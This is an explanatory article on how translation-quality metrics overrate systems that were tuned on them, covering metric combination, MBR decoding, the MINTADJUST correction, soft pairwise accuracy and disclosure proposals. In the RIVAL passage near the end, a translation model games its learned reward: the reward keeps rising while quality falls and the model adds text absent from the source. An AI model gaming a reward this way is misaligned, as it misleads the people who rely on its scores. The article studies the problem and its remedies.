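Adding a metric that makes different errors isn't enough if that metric is weak. Lexical metrics differ greatly from learned ones, but including four of them changed the overall penalty only from 1.28 to 1.27. Adding more metrics doesn't necessarily help either. In German, raters gave outputs chosen with all 14 available metrics a penalty of 2.07, worse than for any of the three broader combinations in the table. Six of the 14 were versions of COMET, XCOMET or CometKiwi. Every metric has equal weight in the average rank, so a family with many versions has a lot of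 influence.

*Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* gives a formula for how much the differences between metrics can help. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, start from a standard result about averaging estimates. If $\hat{u}$ is a candidate's quality according to people, $u_1, \dots, u_K$ are $K$ estimates of it and $\bar{u}$ is their average, then

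$$(\bar{u} - \hat{u})^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_k - \hat{u})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_k - \bar{u})^2$$

The squared error of the metrics' average score equals the average of their squared errors minus the variance of their scores, which Kamigaito and colleagues call *diversity*. Suppose a translation should score 80 and two metrics give it 86 and 78. Their average squared error is 20 and the variance is 16, so the squared error of their average score, 82, is only 4. If the metrics give it 86 and 84 instead, the average squared error is 26 but the variance is only 1, so the squared error of their average score, 85, is 25. Averaging barely helps in the second case because both metrics overrate the translation by similar amounts.

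### Can one metric be combined with copies of itself?

Training a neural network starts from random numbers, so training the same metric several times can produce slightly different versions. Kamigaito and colleagues trained COMET eight times on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020, changing only the random starting point. Their method, metric-augmented MBR decoding, averages each candidate's score over all the versions as well as all the references.

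They tested it on the WMT 2019 news texts, with 64 candidates per sentence and up to 64 references sampled from the model. With 64 references, using eight versions of COMET instead of one raised the COMET score from 85.9 to 86.1 in English–German and from 87.5 to 87.6 in English–Russian.

These gains are tiny. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, even a COMET difference of 0.56 corresponds to only 80% agreement with human raters. The gains were also measured with COMET, so we can't tell from them whether the method reduced COMET's bias or just found translations that COMET generally scores highly.

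There is little reason to expect this to reduce the bias much. Combining versions trained from different starting points may even out some accidental differences between training runs, but all eight versions learned from the same ratings and have the same design. If COMET penalizes wrong numbers too little because of its training data or underlying language model, the other seven probably do too.

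### Why a system tuned on many metrics is harder to evaluate

A system that chooses its outputs using many of the usual metrics tends to score well on all of them, so evaluators can no longer rely on disagreement between metrics to spot an inflated score. The next table compares two of Kovacs and colleagues' metric combinations. The automatic scores are averages over 14 language pairs, and the human scores cover six of those pairs.

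| Judge | Greedy decoding | Two-step, MetricX only | Average rank, with lexical |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET (used by neither) | 82.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| CometKiwi-XXL (used by neither) | 76.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| COMET | 85.2 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.7 | 57.4 |
| **Human raters, MQM (lower is better)** | **1.52** | **1.53** | **1.27** |

XCOMET and CometKiwi were not used to choose either system's outputs, but their scores don't distinguish the system that improved from the one that didn't. COMET, BLEURT and chrF do distinguish them, with the MetricX-only system scoring lower than greedy decoding on all three. Those lower scores would have warned an evaluator that something was wrong.

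The average-rank system scored better than greedy decoding on 12 of the 14 automatic metrics in the full results, and the human ratings confirm that the translations had improved. Without those ratings, the COMET, BLEURT and chrF scores would be weak evidence, because those metrics had helped choose the outputs and could have risen together even if the translations hadn't improved.

The idealised model of the winner's score shows how this can happen. Suppose again that a system chooses among 20 candidates and that quality and each metric's error have a standard deviation of 1. Any two metrics' errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. If the system averages $K$ metrics, the variance of the remaining error is

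$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Adding metrics shrinks $(1-\rho)/K$, the part that comes from the metrics' separate errors, but does not change $\rho$, the part that comes from their shared errors. The table shows the expected gain over an average candidate.

| Metrics averaged | Real gain in quality | Gain on the metrics used | Gain on a held-out metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.64 | 1.98 |
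| 2 | 1.41 | 2.47 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.32 | 2.25 |

The translations get better as the system uses more metrics, and the metrics it uses exaggerate the gain less. But the held-out metric exaggerates it more, by 0.75 with ten metrics and 0.66 with one, because shared errors have more influence on the choice. The held-out metric also gives almost the same result as the ten metrics, so an evaluator could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

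The model assumes that the held-out metric is as closely related to the others as they are to one another. If its errors were independent of theirs, it would show the real gain of 1.50. A developer who combines metrics therefore needs to hold out a different kind of metric rather than another version of COMET. However, the most independent metric may also be the one that would improve the combination most.

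Averaging several metrics in the evaluation doesn't solve the problem either, because a team can tune on the same average or on metrics closely related to its components, as the Shy-hunyuan-MT team did in 2025. That system fell about as far from AutoRank to the human ranking as CommandA-WMT, whose team reported using only MetricX in its MBR decoding. GemTrans, whose reward also combined several metrics, fell much less. These systems differ in too many other ways to show whether combining metrics made the difference.

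### Newer methods that don't combine metrics

Two papers from 2026 try to improve the choice of output without using up more metrics. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe combining metrics as an external workaround and try instead to remove the errors from a single metric's scores. MBR decoding produces a table of scores with a row for each candidate and a column for each reference. Their method standardises this table, uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simpler patterns, and rebuilds it from only the strongest ones. It then chooses the candidate with the best average score.

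Soetedjo and colleagues report gains on metrics that the system did not use for decoding. The method works better with neural metrics than with lexical ones, whose scores are harder to separate into a strong consensus and noise. It also uses only one metric, which leaves the others held out for evaluation.

However, the decomposition probably can't remove the most worrying kind of bias. If COMET overrates a candidate's smooth phrasing whichever reference it uses, all the scores in that candidate's row are too high. A very good translation would produce a similarly simple, consistent pattern, so the decomposition has no obvious way to distinguish the two. It is better suited to removing odd scores that depend on a particular reference, which averaging over many references already reduces.

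The University of Amsterdam replaced trained metrics with a language-model judge for its WMT 2026 entry. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each produce eight translations by repeatedly revising their own output. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares the translations in pairs, taking each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position, and selects the one with the best win-loss record.

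Wu and colleagues tested the judge on about 200 source texts for each of two language pairs from WMT 2025, with eight human-rated translations of each text. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, and how often its top choice was also the raters' favourite. A random choice would match the raters' favourite 12.5% of the time.

| Judge | Chinese: tau | Chinese: best choice | Russian: tau | Russian: best choice |
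|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.224 | 20.2% | 0.306 | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.023 | 18.2% | 0.064 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.016 | 15.7% | 0.049 | 16.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained metrics "completely fail" at this task. The Russian results support this conclusion better than the Chinese ones, where the judge found the best translation in only about four more texts than MetricX did. The test may be unusually hard for trained metrics, because some of the systems had already used such metrics to choose their outputs or train their models. But in MBR decoding, all the candidates can come from one model that hasn't been tuned on a metric.

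If trained metrics are this poor at ranking strong translations, combining them may help less than it did in 2024. Neither study settles this, because Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluation used translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Wu and colleagues didn't test a combination of metrics.

The Amsterdam system keeps the trained metrics held out for evaluation, but it uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge, which makes that model unsuitable as an evaluator. The judge may also favour Gemini's translations over GPT-5.4's when it makes the final choice. WMT's human ratings for 2026 should show how good the choices were, but they can't be used to separate the effect of the judge from that of the repeated revisions.

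## Can inflated scores be corrected afterwards?

The evidence so far suggests that inflated scores can be only partly corrected. Pombal and colleagues developed MINTADJUST, a method that estimates what COMET score a translation would normally get, given its scores on other metrics. They tested it on Tower-70B, whose WMT 2024 translations were selected using COMET. When Tower was compared with its strongest rivals, the corrected scores matched human ratings slightly better than the raw COMET scores did, but across all systems the difference was negligible. Researchers have also proposed training metrics that are harder to exploit and asking developers to disclose which metrics they used, but have tested these ideas even less.

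### How MINTADJUST works

When a system chooses its outputs with COMET, their COMET scores come out higher than their scores on other metrics would lead one to expect. MINTADJUST learns the usual relationship between the metrics from translations that COMET didn't help to choose:

1. Collect translations of the test set from at least one system that didn't choose its outputs with a metric. The main experiment used Tower's own greedy translations.
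2. Score every segment with COMET and with several other metrics, here chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a random forest for each language pair to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
4. Run the forest on every segment from every system in the ranking, and use its predictions in place of the COMET scores.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts segments into groups by a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the CometKiwi score is above 0.80. For a new segment, it predicts the average COMET score of the training segments in the same group. The trees differ because each is built from a different random sample of the training segments. Pombal and colleagues used 1,000 trees with at most four tests in a row, so no tree has more than 16 groups.

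The next table works through one segment with invented numbers and only three trees.

| Score for one segment | Tower, chosen with COMET | Rival system |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| CometKiwi | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| XCOMET | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| chrF | 46 | 55 |
| Prediction of tree 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Prediction of tree 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Prediction of tree 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
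| **Corrected COMET score** | **0.87** | **0.88** |

Suppose tree 1 takes the segments with a CometKiwi score above 0.80 and splits them by whether chrF is above 50. Tower's translation falls in the group with high CometKiwi and low chrF, where the training segments had an average COMET score of 0.86. The rival's falls in the group where both are high, with an average of 0.88. Averaging the predictions of all three trees turns Tower's lead of 0.03 into a deficit of 0.01.

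The forest combines the held-out metrics into a corrected score on COMET's scale, without using Tower's COMET score of 0.91. The method has the advantage that it needs no human ratings and can run on the same test set that an evaluator wants to score. But because it relies on the held-out metrics, the correction can only be as unbiased as they are.

### Which errors can the correction remove?

Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the other metrics are partly biased too, but they expect the distortion there to be weaker and hope that using many metrics will dilute each one's bias.

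Another problem is that the forest learns to match COMET rather than human ratings, so it relies most on the metrics that best predict COMET. Some of them may predict it well because they make the same mistakes.

The idealised model of the winner's score shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that quality and each metric's error have a standard deviation of 1, and that a system chooses among 20 candidates with COMET. Metric A's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with COMET's, while metric B's errors are independent of both. A and B are equally good at measuring quality, but the best linear prediction of COMET from the two is

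$$\widehat{\text{COMET}} = \tfrac{2}{3}A + \tfrac{1}{6}B$$

so A gets four times the weight of B. The table compares the tuned system with an untuned one whose translations are just as good. Its figures come from the model, not from real metrics.

| Judge | Gain of the tuned system | Gain of an equally good untuned system | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 2.64 | 1.32 | 100% |
| Metric A | 1.98 | 1.32 | 50% |
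| Metric B | 1.32 | 1.32 | none |
| Plain average of A and B | 1.65 | 1.32 | 25% |
| Corrected COMET | 1.54 | 1.10 | 40% |

The correction removes more than half of the exaggeration, but a plain average of the two held-out metrics does better, and metric B alone does best. These numbers don't carry over directly to a random forest, which isn't a linear formula, but the preference for metrics that resemble COMET probably does.

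### How to measure agreement with the human ranking

To find out whether the correction worked, Pombal and colleagues compared its ranking with the human one using soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, introduced this measure, and WMT adopted it for its 2024 metrics task. For $N$ systems, the formula is

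$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

where $p^h_{ij}$ is the p-value for the claim that system $i$ is better than system $j$ according to people, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the p-value for the same claim according to the metric. The sum covers every pair of systems, and the factor in front turns it into an average.

The p-values come from a permutation test, which randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores for each source segment, then computes the difference between the systems' average scores. Thompson and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the random difference is at least as large as the real one. A clear lead for system $i$ gives a p-value near 0, a clear lead for system $j$ gives one near 1, and a tie gives about 0.5.

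Here is an invented example with Tower as system $i$ and three rivals.

| Rival | Human p-value | Raw COMET p-value | Agreement | Corrected p-value | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Strong system B | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Weak system C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **Average (SPA)** | | | **0.48** | | **0.65** |

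Both the raw and the corrected scores put Tower ahead of all three rivals, but human raters preferred A and B to Tower. Pairwise accuracy, which counts how often the metric ranks a pair of systems the same way the raters do, would be one in three either way. SPA rises because the correction lowers the confidence in the two wrong results. That is an improvement, but it shows that SPA can rise without the ranking getting better.

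Thompson and colleagues prefer SPA because ordinary pairwise accuracy is too coarse. On the 14 English–German systems of WMT 2022, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, whereas SPA gave each metric a different value. Across six test sets, SPA also produced 31% more significant differences between metrics.

### Did the correction rank Tower better?

Pombal and colleagues tested the correction on the WMT 2024 comparisons between Tower and competing systems, where the held-out learned metrics had done no better than COMET.

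| Method | All pairs with Tower | Only pairs with the strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| Segment-level AutoRank | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.8080 | 0.6506 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction improved on raw COMET by 0.0001 across all rivals, which is negligible in practice, and by 0.0071 against the strongest rivals. The larger figure is based on at most three comparisons per language pair, and the results have no confidence intervals.

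AutoRank here uses the same four metrics as MINTADJUST, not the two that the WMT organisers used. It scored 0.8199, exactly the same as XCOMET, and the two appear to match in every language pair. (The published table seems to have swapped the rows of the two AutoRank versions, since each row's average matches the other version's overall score.) They probably match because both put Tower ahead of every rival with near-total confidence. All their p-values are then close to 0, and SPA depends only on the human p-values. A rule that always ranked Tower first with complete certainty, regardless of the translations, would therefore also have scored about 0.82. This rule does well because Tower really did beat most of its rivals, and neither COMET nor MINTADJUST scored much higher.

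SPA changed more in some language pairs than it did on average. The correction raised it in seven pairs, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two. The largest gain was in English–Japanese, from 0.548 to 0.602, where raters had placed Tower only sixth. The largest loss was in English–Ukrainian, from 0.814 to 0.715, where Tower had come second and no entry had significantly beaten it. That loss cancelled out almost all the gains in other pairs.

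With about ten systems in the Ukrainian ranking, one comparison going from completely right to completely wrong would cause a drop of roughly 0.10. The correction may therefore have pushed Tower below a system it should have outranked. If so, the correction lowered Tower's score too much in Ukrainian and too little in Japanese, where even the corrected scores agreed poorly with the raters.

MetaMetrics-MT, an existing method for combining metrics, learns to predict human scores instead of COMET scores. Pombal and colleagues rebuilt it with their own random forest and trained it on WMT 2023 ratings, but it did worse than MINTADJUST. They point out that the training data included no Icelandic or Hindi, but that can't be the whole reason, because MetaMetrics-MT's biggest shortfall compared with COMET was in English–German, which the data covered.

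They also checked individual segments. For two translations of the same source, they recorded whether each method ranked higher the one that people had scored higher.

| Method | All pairs with Tower | Only pairs with the strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.4955 | 0.4458 |
| XCOMET | 0.4968 | 0.4510 |
| Segment-level AutoRank | 0.4978 | 0.4509 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.4956 | 0.4551 |

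These values look worse than chance because of how ties were counted. When people gave two translations the same score, a method got credit only if its own two scores were exactly equal, which rarely happens with a metric that has many decimal places. As with whole systems, there is a small gain against strong rivals and practically none overall.

### Segment-level AutoRank and the choice of inputs

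The segment-level AutoRank is Pombal and colleagues' simpler alternative. The ordinary AutoRank scales system averages, but the segment-level version first scales each metric's segment scores to a range from 1 to the total number of segments across all systems. It then averages the scaled scores over the metrics, and finally over each system's segments.

Pombal and colleagues attribute its better results to the segment-level information it preserves, but this needs some qualification. Scaling and averaging are both linear, so a system's final score is still a weighted sum of its average metric scores. Only the weights change, and each now depends on the spread of that metric's segment scores. The segment scores also allow a permutation test on the combined score, which can show that a lead is narrow. The random forest isn't linear, so it can make fuller use of the segments.

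The set of input metrics mattered more than the choice of method. The table shows SPA over all pairs with Tower. Its last three columns show MINTADJUST trained on different systems' translations.

| Input metrics | Segment-level AutoRank | Trained on Tower (greedy) | Trained on Claude | Trained on all other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.8190 | 0.8278 | 0.8263 | 0.8347 |
| All available, except COMET | 0.8334 | 0.8356 | 0.8338 | 0.8356 |
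| Reference-based only | 0.8457 | 0.8512 | 0.8615 | **0.8656** |
| Learned only | 0.8199 | 0.8225 | 0.8205 | 0.8236 |
| QE only | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 |
| Lexical only | 0.5605 | 0.6074 | 0.6014 | 0.6505 |

With reference-based inputs, MINTADJUST reached 0.8656, a much more convincing improvement on COMET's 0.8277. With QE metrics alone, every method scored 0.8199, the same as always declaring Tower the winner. A regression cannot detect that Tower is overrated if none of its inputs contains any sign of it.

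The reference-based group mixes lexical and learned metrics: chrF, BLEU, BLEURT, XCOMET and MetricX. Neither kind did well alone, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining metrics that overrate Tower with metrics that underrate it. The results for chrF fit this explanation. It was the most accurate method in Icelandic, Japanese, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese, where people ranked Tower third or lower, but it was far worse than the learned metrics in most other pairs. The two opposite biases may happen to cancel out for Tower but not for another system.

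The segment-level AutoRank used the same inputs without the forest and reached 0.8457, so it achieved more than half of the improvement from 0.8199 to 0.8656. An evaluator who doesn't want to train a model for each language pair could get much of the benefit by averaging.

The 0.8656 may itself be inflated by the winner's curse, because it is the best result from 18 versions of MINTADJUST that Pombal and colleagues compared on the same human ratings they used to report it. All three versions with reference-based inputs did better than the other 15, so the advantage is probably not just luck, but it needs to be tested on new systems.

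### When could an evaluator use MINTADJUST?

An evaluator first has to know which metric needs correcting. Pombal and colleagues knew this for Tower because it is their own company's system, but outsiders can't know it for the anonymous online services.

The method also needs translations from systems that the metric didn't influence, but it doesn't need an untuned version of the same system, which evaluators rarely have. Training on Claude's translations worked about as well as training on Tower's greedy ones, and training on all the other available systems worked slightly better. In a contest where many teams use metrics, it may be hard to find enough unaffected systems.

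Tower's greedy translations aren't a perfectly clean baseline either, because Tower's developers filtered its training data with metrics. If a forest is trained on those translations, any indirect influence from that filtering becomes part of its baseline, so at best it can correct the effect of MBR decoding. Training the forest on Claude's translations avoids this particular problem.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Tower was the only affected system in the test, and it used only one metric for decoding. Shy-hunyuan-MT's XCOMET scores would be harder to correct, because the correction would need other metrics that didn't overrate the system, and even MetricX seems to have overrated it. Nobody has reported trying MINTADJUST on a system like this.

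### Can better training make metrics harder to exploit?

Another option is to repair the metric itself. Kovacs and colleagues suggest generating translations with MBR decoding or QE reranking, having people rate them, and training a metric on the ratings. The metric would then learn from translations that earlier metrics overrated. Such translations are rare in most training data, which consists of ordinary system outputs.

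They left this to future work but released their nearly 30,000 ratings, which would be an obvious place to start. The dataset is small compared with the roughly 640,000 ratings used to train the 2020 COMET model, and all its machine translations come from a single model.

Kovacs and colleagues warn that collecting such ratings is slow and expensive, and that the resulting metric might work only for the translation model and utility metric used to produce its training examples. If the new metric is good, developers will also want to use it to choose outputs, and their systems will then select translations that it overrates.

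The closest existing test is a 2022 experiment by Amrhein and Sennrich, who retrained COMET on synthetic errors. The retrained metric chose translations with more correct numbers and names, but both improvements were only partial. They measured the accuracy of names with an F1-score, which combines the share of the reference's names that a translation preserves with the share of the translation's names that are correct. In translations into German, this score rose from 54.2 to 60.5, compared with 70.0 for beam search. In translations into English, it rose only from 65.3 to 66.5, compared with 71.6 for beam search.

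Kovacs and colleagues think adversarial training might be a better approach. It trains two models against each other, one to produce translations and the other to detect errors in them, and both keep improving. Training a metric this way would expose new weaknesses as the translation model found them.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, tried a version of this idea on informal Chinese–English video subtitles. They first trained an ordinary reward model to distinguish translations by GPT-4o, treated as strong, from those by a smaller Qwen model, treated as weak, and it reached 99.5% accuracy. But when they used it to train the Qwen model, the reward kept rising while the translations were worse than those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same source texts. The Qwen model had also learned to add translations of text that wasn't in the source.

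The reward model had learned only from the Qwen model's original outputs, so it couldn't cope with the new kind of translation that training produced. Li and colleagues therefore alternated between updating the reward model $r$ and the translation model $\pi$, with the objective

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, \pi(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{strong}})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the source text and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong translation. The reward model learns to widen the score gap between the strong translations and the current model's, and the translation model learns to close it. A limit keeps $\pi$ from moving too far from its starting point. The reward model also trains on some outputs from earlier rounds so that it can still detect old weaknesses.

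This alone was unstable, so Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores, which tied it more closely to the wording of the strong translations. They report better translations than their baselines, but they evaluated the subtitles with CometKiwi and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had also written the strong translations. They wanted to train a better translation system, not to rank systems fairly.

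A reward model of this kind would be a poor metric for comparing systems. Its training always labels the GPT-4o translation as better than the current model's, even if the current model has caught up, so the reward model would probably favour systems that resemble GPT-4o. An adversarial metric for evaluation would need people to say which of the new translations are really worse, which brings back the cost of human ratings.

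*Mending the Holes* (2026) also addresses reward hacking during the training of a multilingual translation model. If such methods work, they will leave less inflation to correct, but they don't help evaluators with systems that are already trained.

### What should developers disclose?

Every correction depends on knowing which metric influenced a system and how the developers calculated its scores. Published papers often omit even the details of the calculation. Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that cite COMET and found that 50 of them (12%) reported COMET scores without stating which COMET model produced them.

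COMET scores also depend on the software version. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same translations with the same COMET model under two versions of the software. The newer version raised the English–German score from 0.796 to 0.837 and lowered the English–Chinese score from 0.911 to 0.862. The English–Chinese drop of 0.049 is about four times the gain that Pombal and colleagues measured for that language pair when they used COMET for MBR decoding. A reader who compares scores from two papers could therefore mistake a software update for a better system, or miss a case of metric bias.

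Running COMET at lower numerical precision can do even more damage. With 8-bit numbers on an ordinary processor, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as humans did fell from 88.5% to 38.5%. Going from 32 to 16 bits made practically no difference.

To make reporting easier, Zouhar and colleagues released sacreCOMET, a small program that prints a signature with the Python and COMET versions, the numerical precision and the model name. The signature lets anyone repeat the scoring under the same conditions. The program can also look up the right paper to cite.

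A sacreCOMET signature describes only the scoring, so two systems can have identical signatures even if one of them used COMET to choose every output. Disclosing MBR decoding, as Zouhar and colleagues ask, would cover only part of the problem. The signature would be more useful for detecting metric bias if it came with a list of every metric used in development, including the exact version. The list's accuracy would still depend on the developers' honesty and on whether they know how others built the models and data they started from.

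Pombal and colleagues suggest that contest organisers could go further and divide the metrics into two groups, one for development and the other for evaluation only. They doubt that banning the evaluation metrics from development would be enough. The two groups would also need to have few errors in common, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that. They also suggest studying whether metrics that estimate their own uncertainty give higher uncertainty estimates for translations that exploit them.

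All of these proposals lack data. Pombal and colleagues call for more datasets that contain both human ratings and systems known to have used metrics. WMT's evaluation tasks could provide them. In the 2025 tasks, large language models ranked systems well, but reference-based metrics did better on individual segments, so neither can obviously replace the other.

The 2026 task will use human ratings of translations from that year's general translation contest, according to WMT26 (2026). Participants in its error-detection part mark the errors in each translation, and the organisers plan to compare the results with baselines that include XCOMET and several language models. The published scoring rules include no separate score for metric-tuned systems, but researchers could calculate one afterwards by matching the ratings with what the translation teams disclose about their use of metrics. The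 task also accepts challenge sets on particular weaknesses. A set of human-rated translations chosen by MBR decoding would directly test which metrics overrate them.
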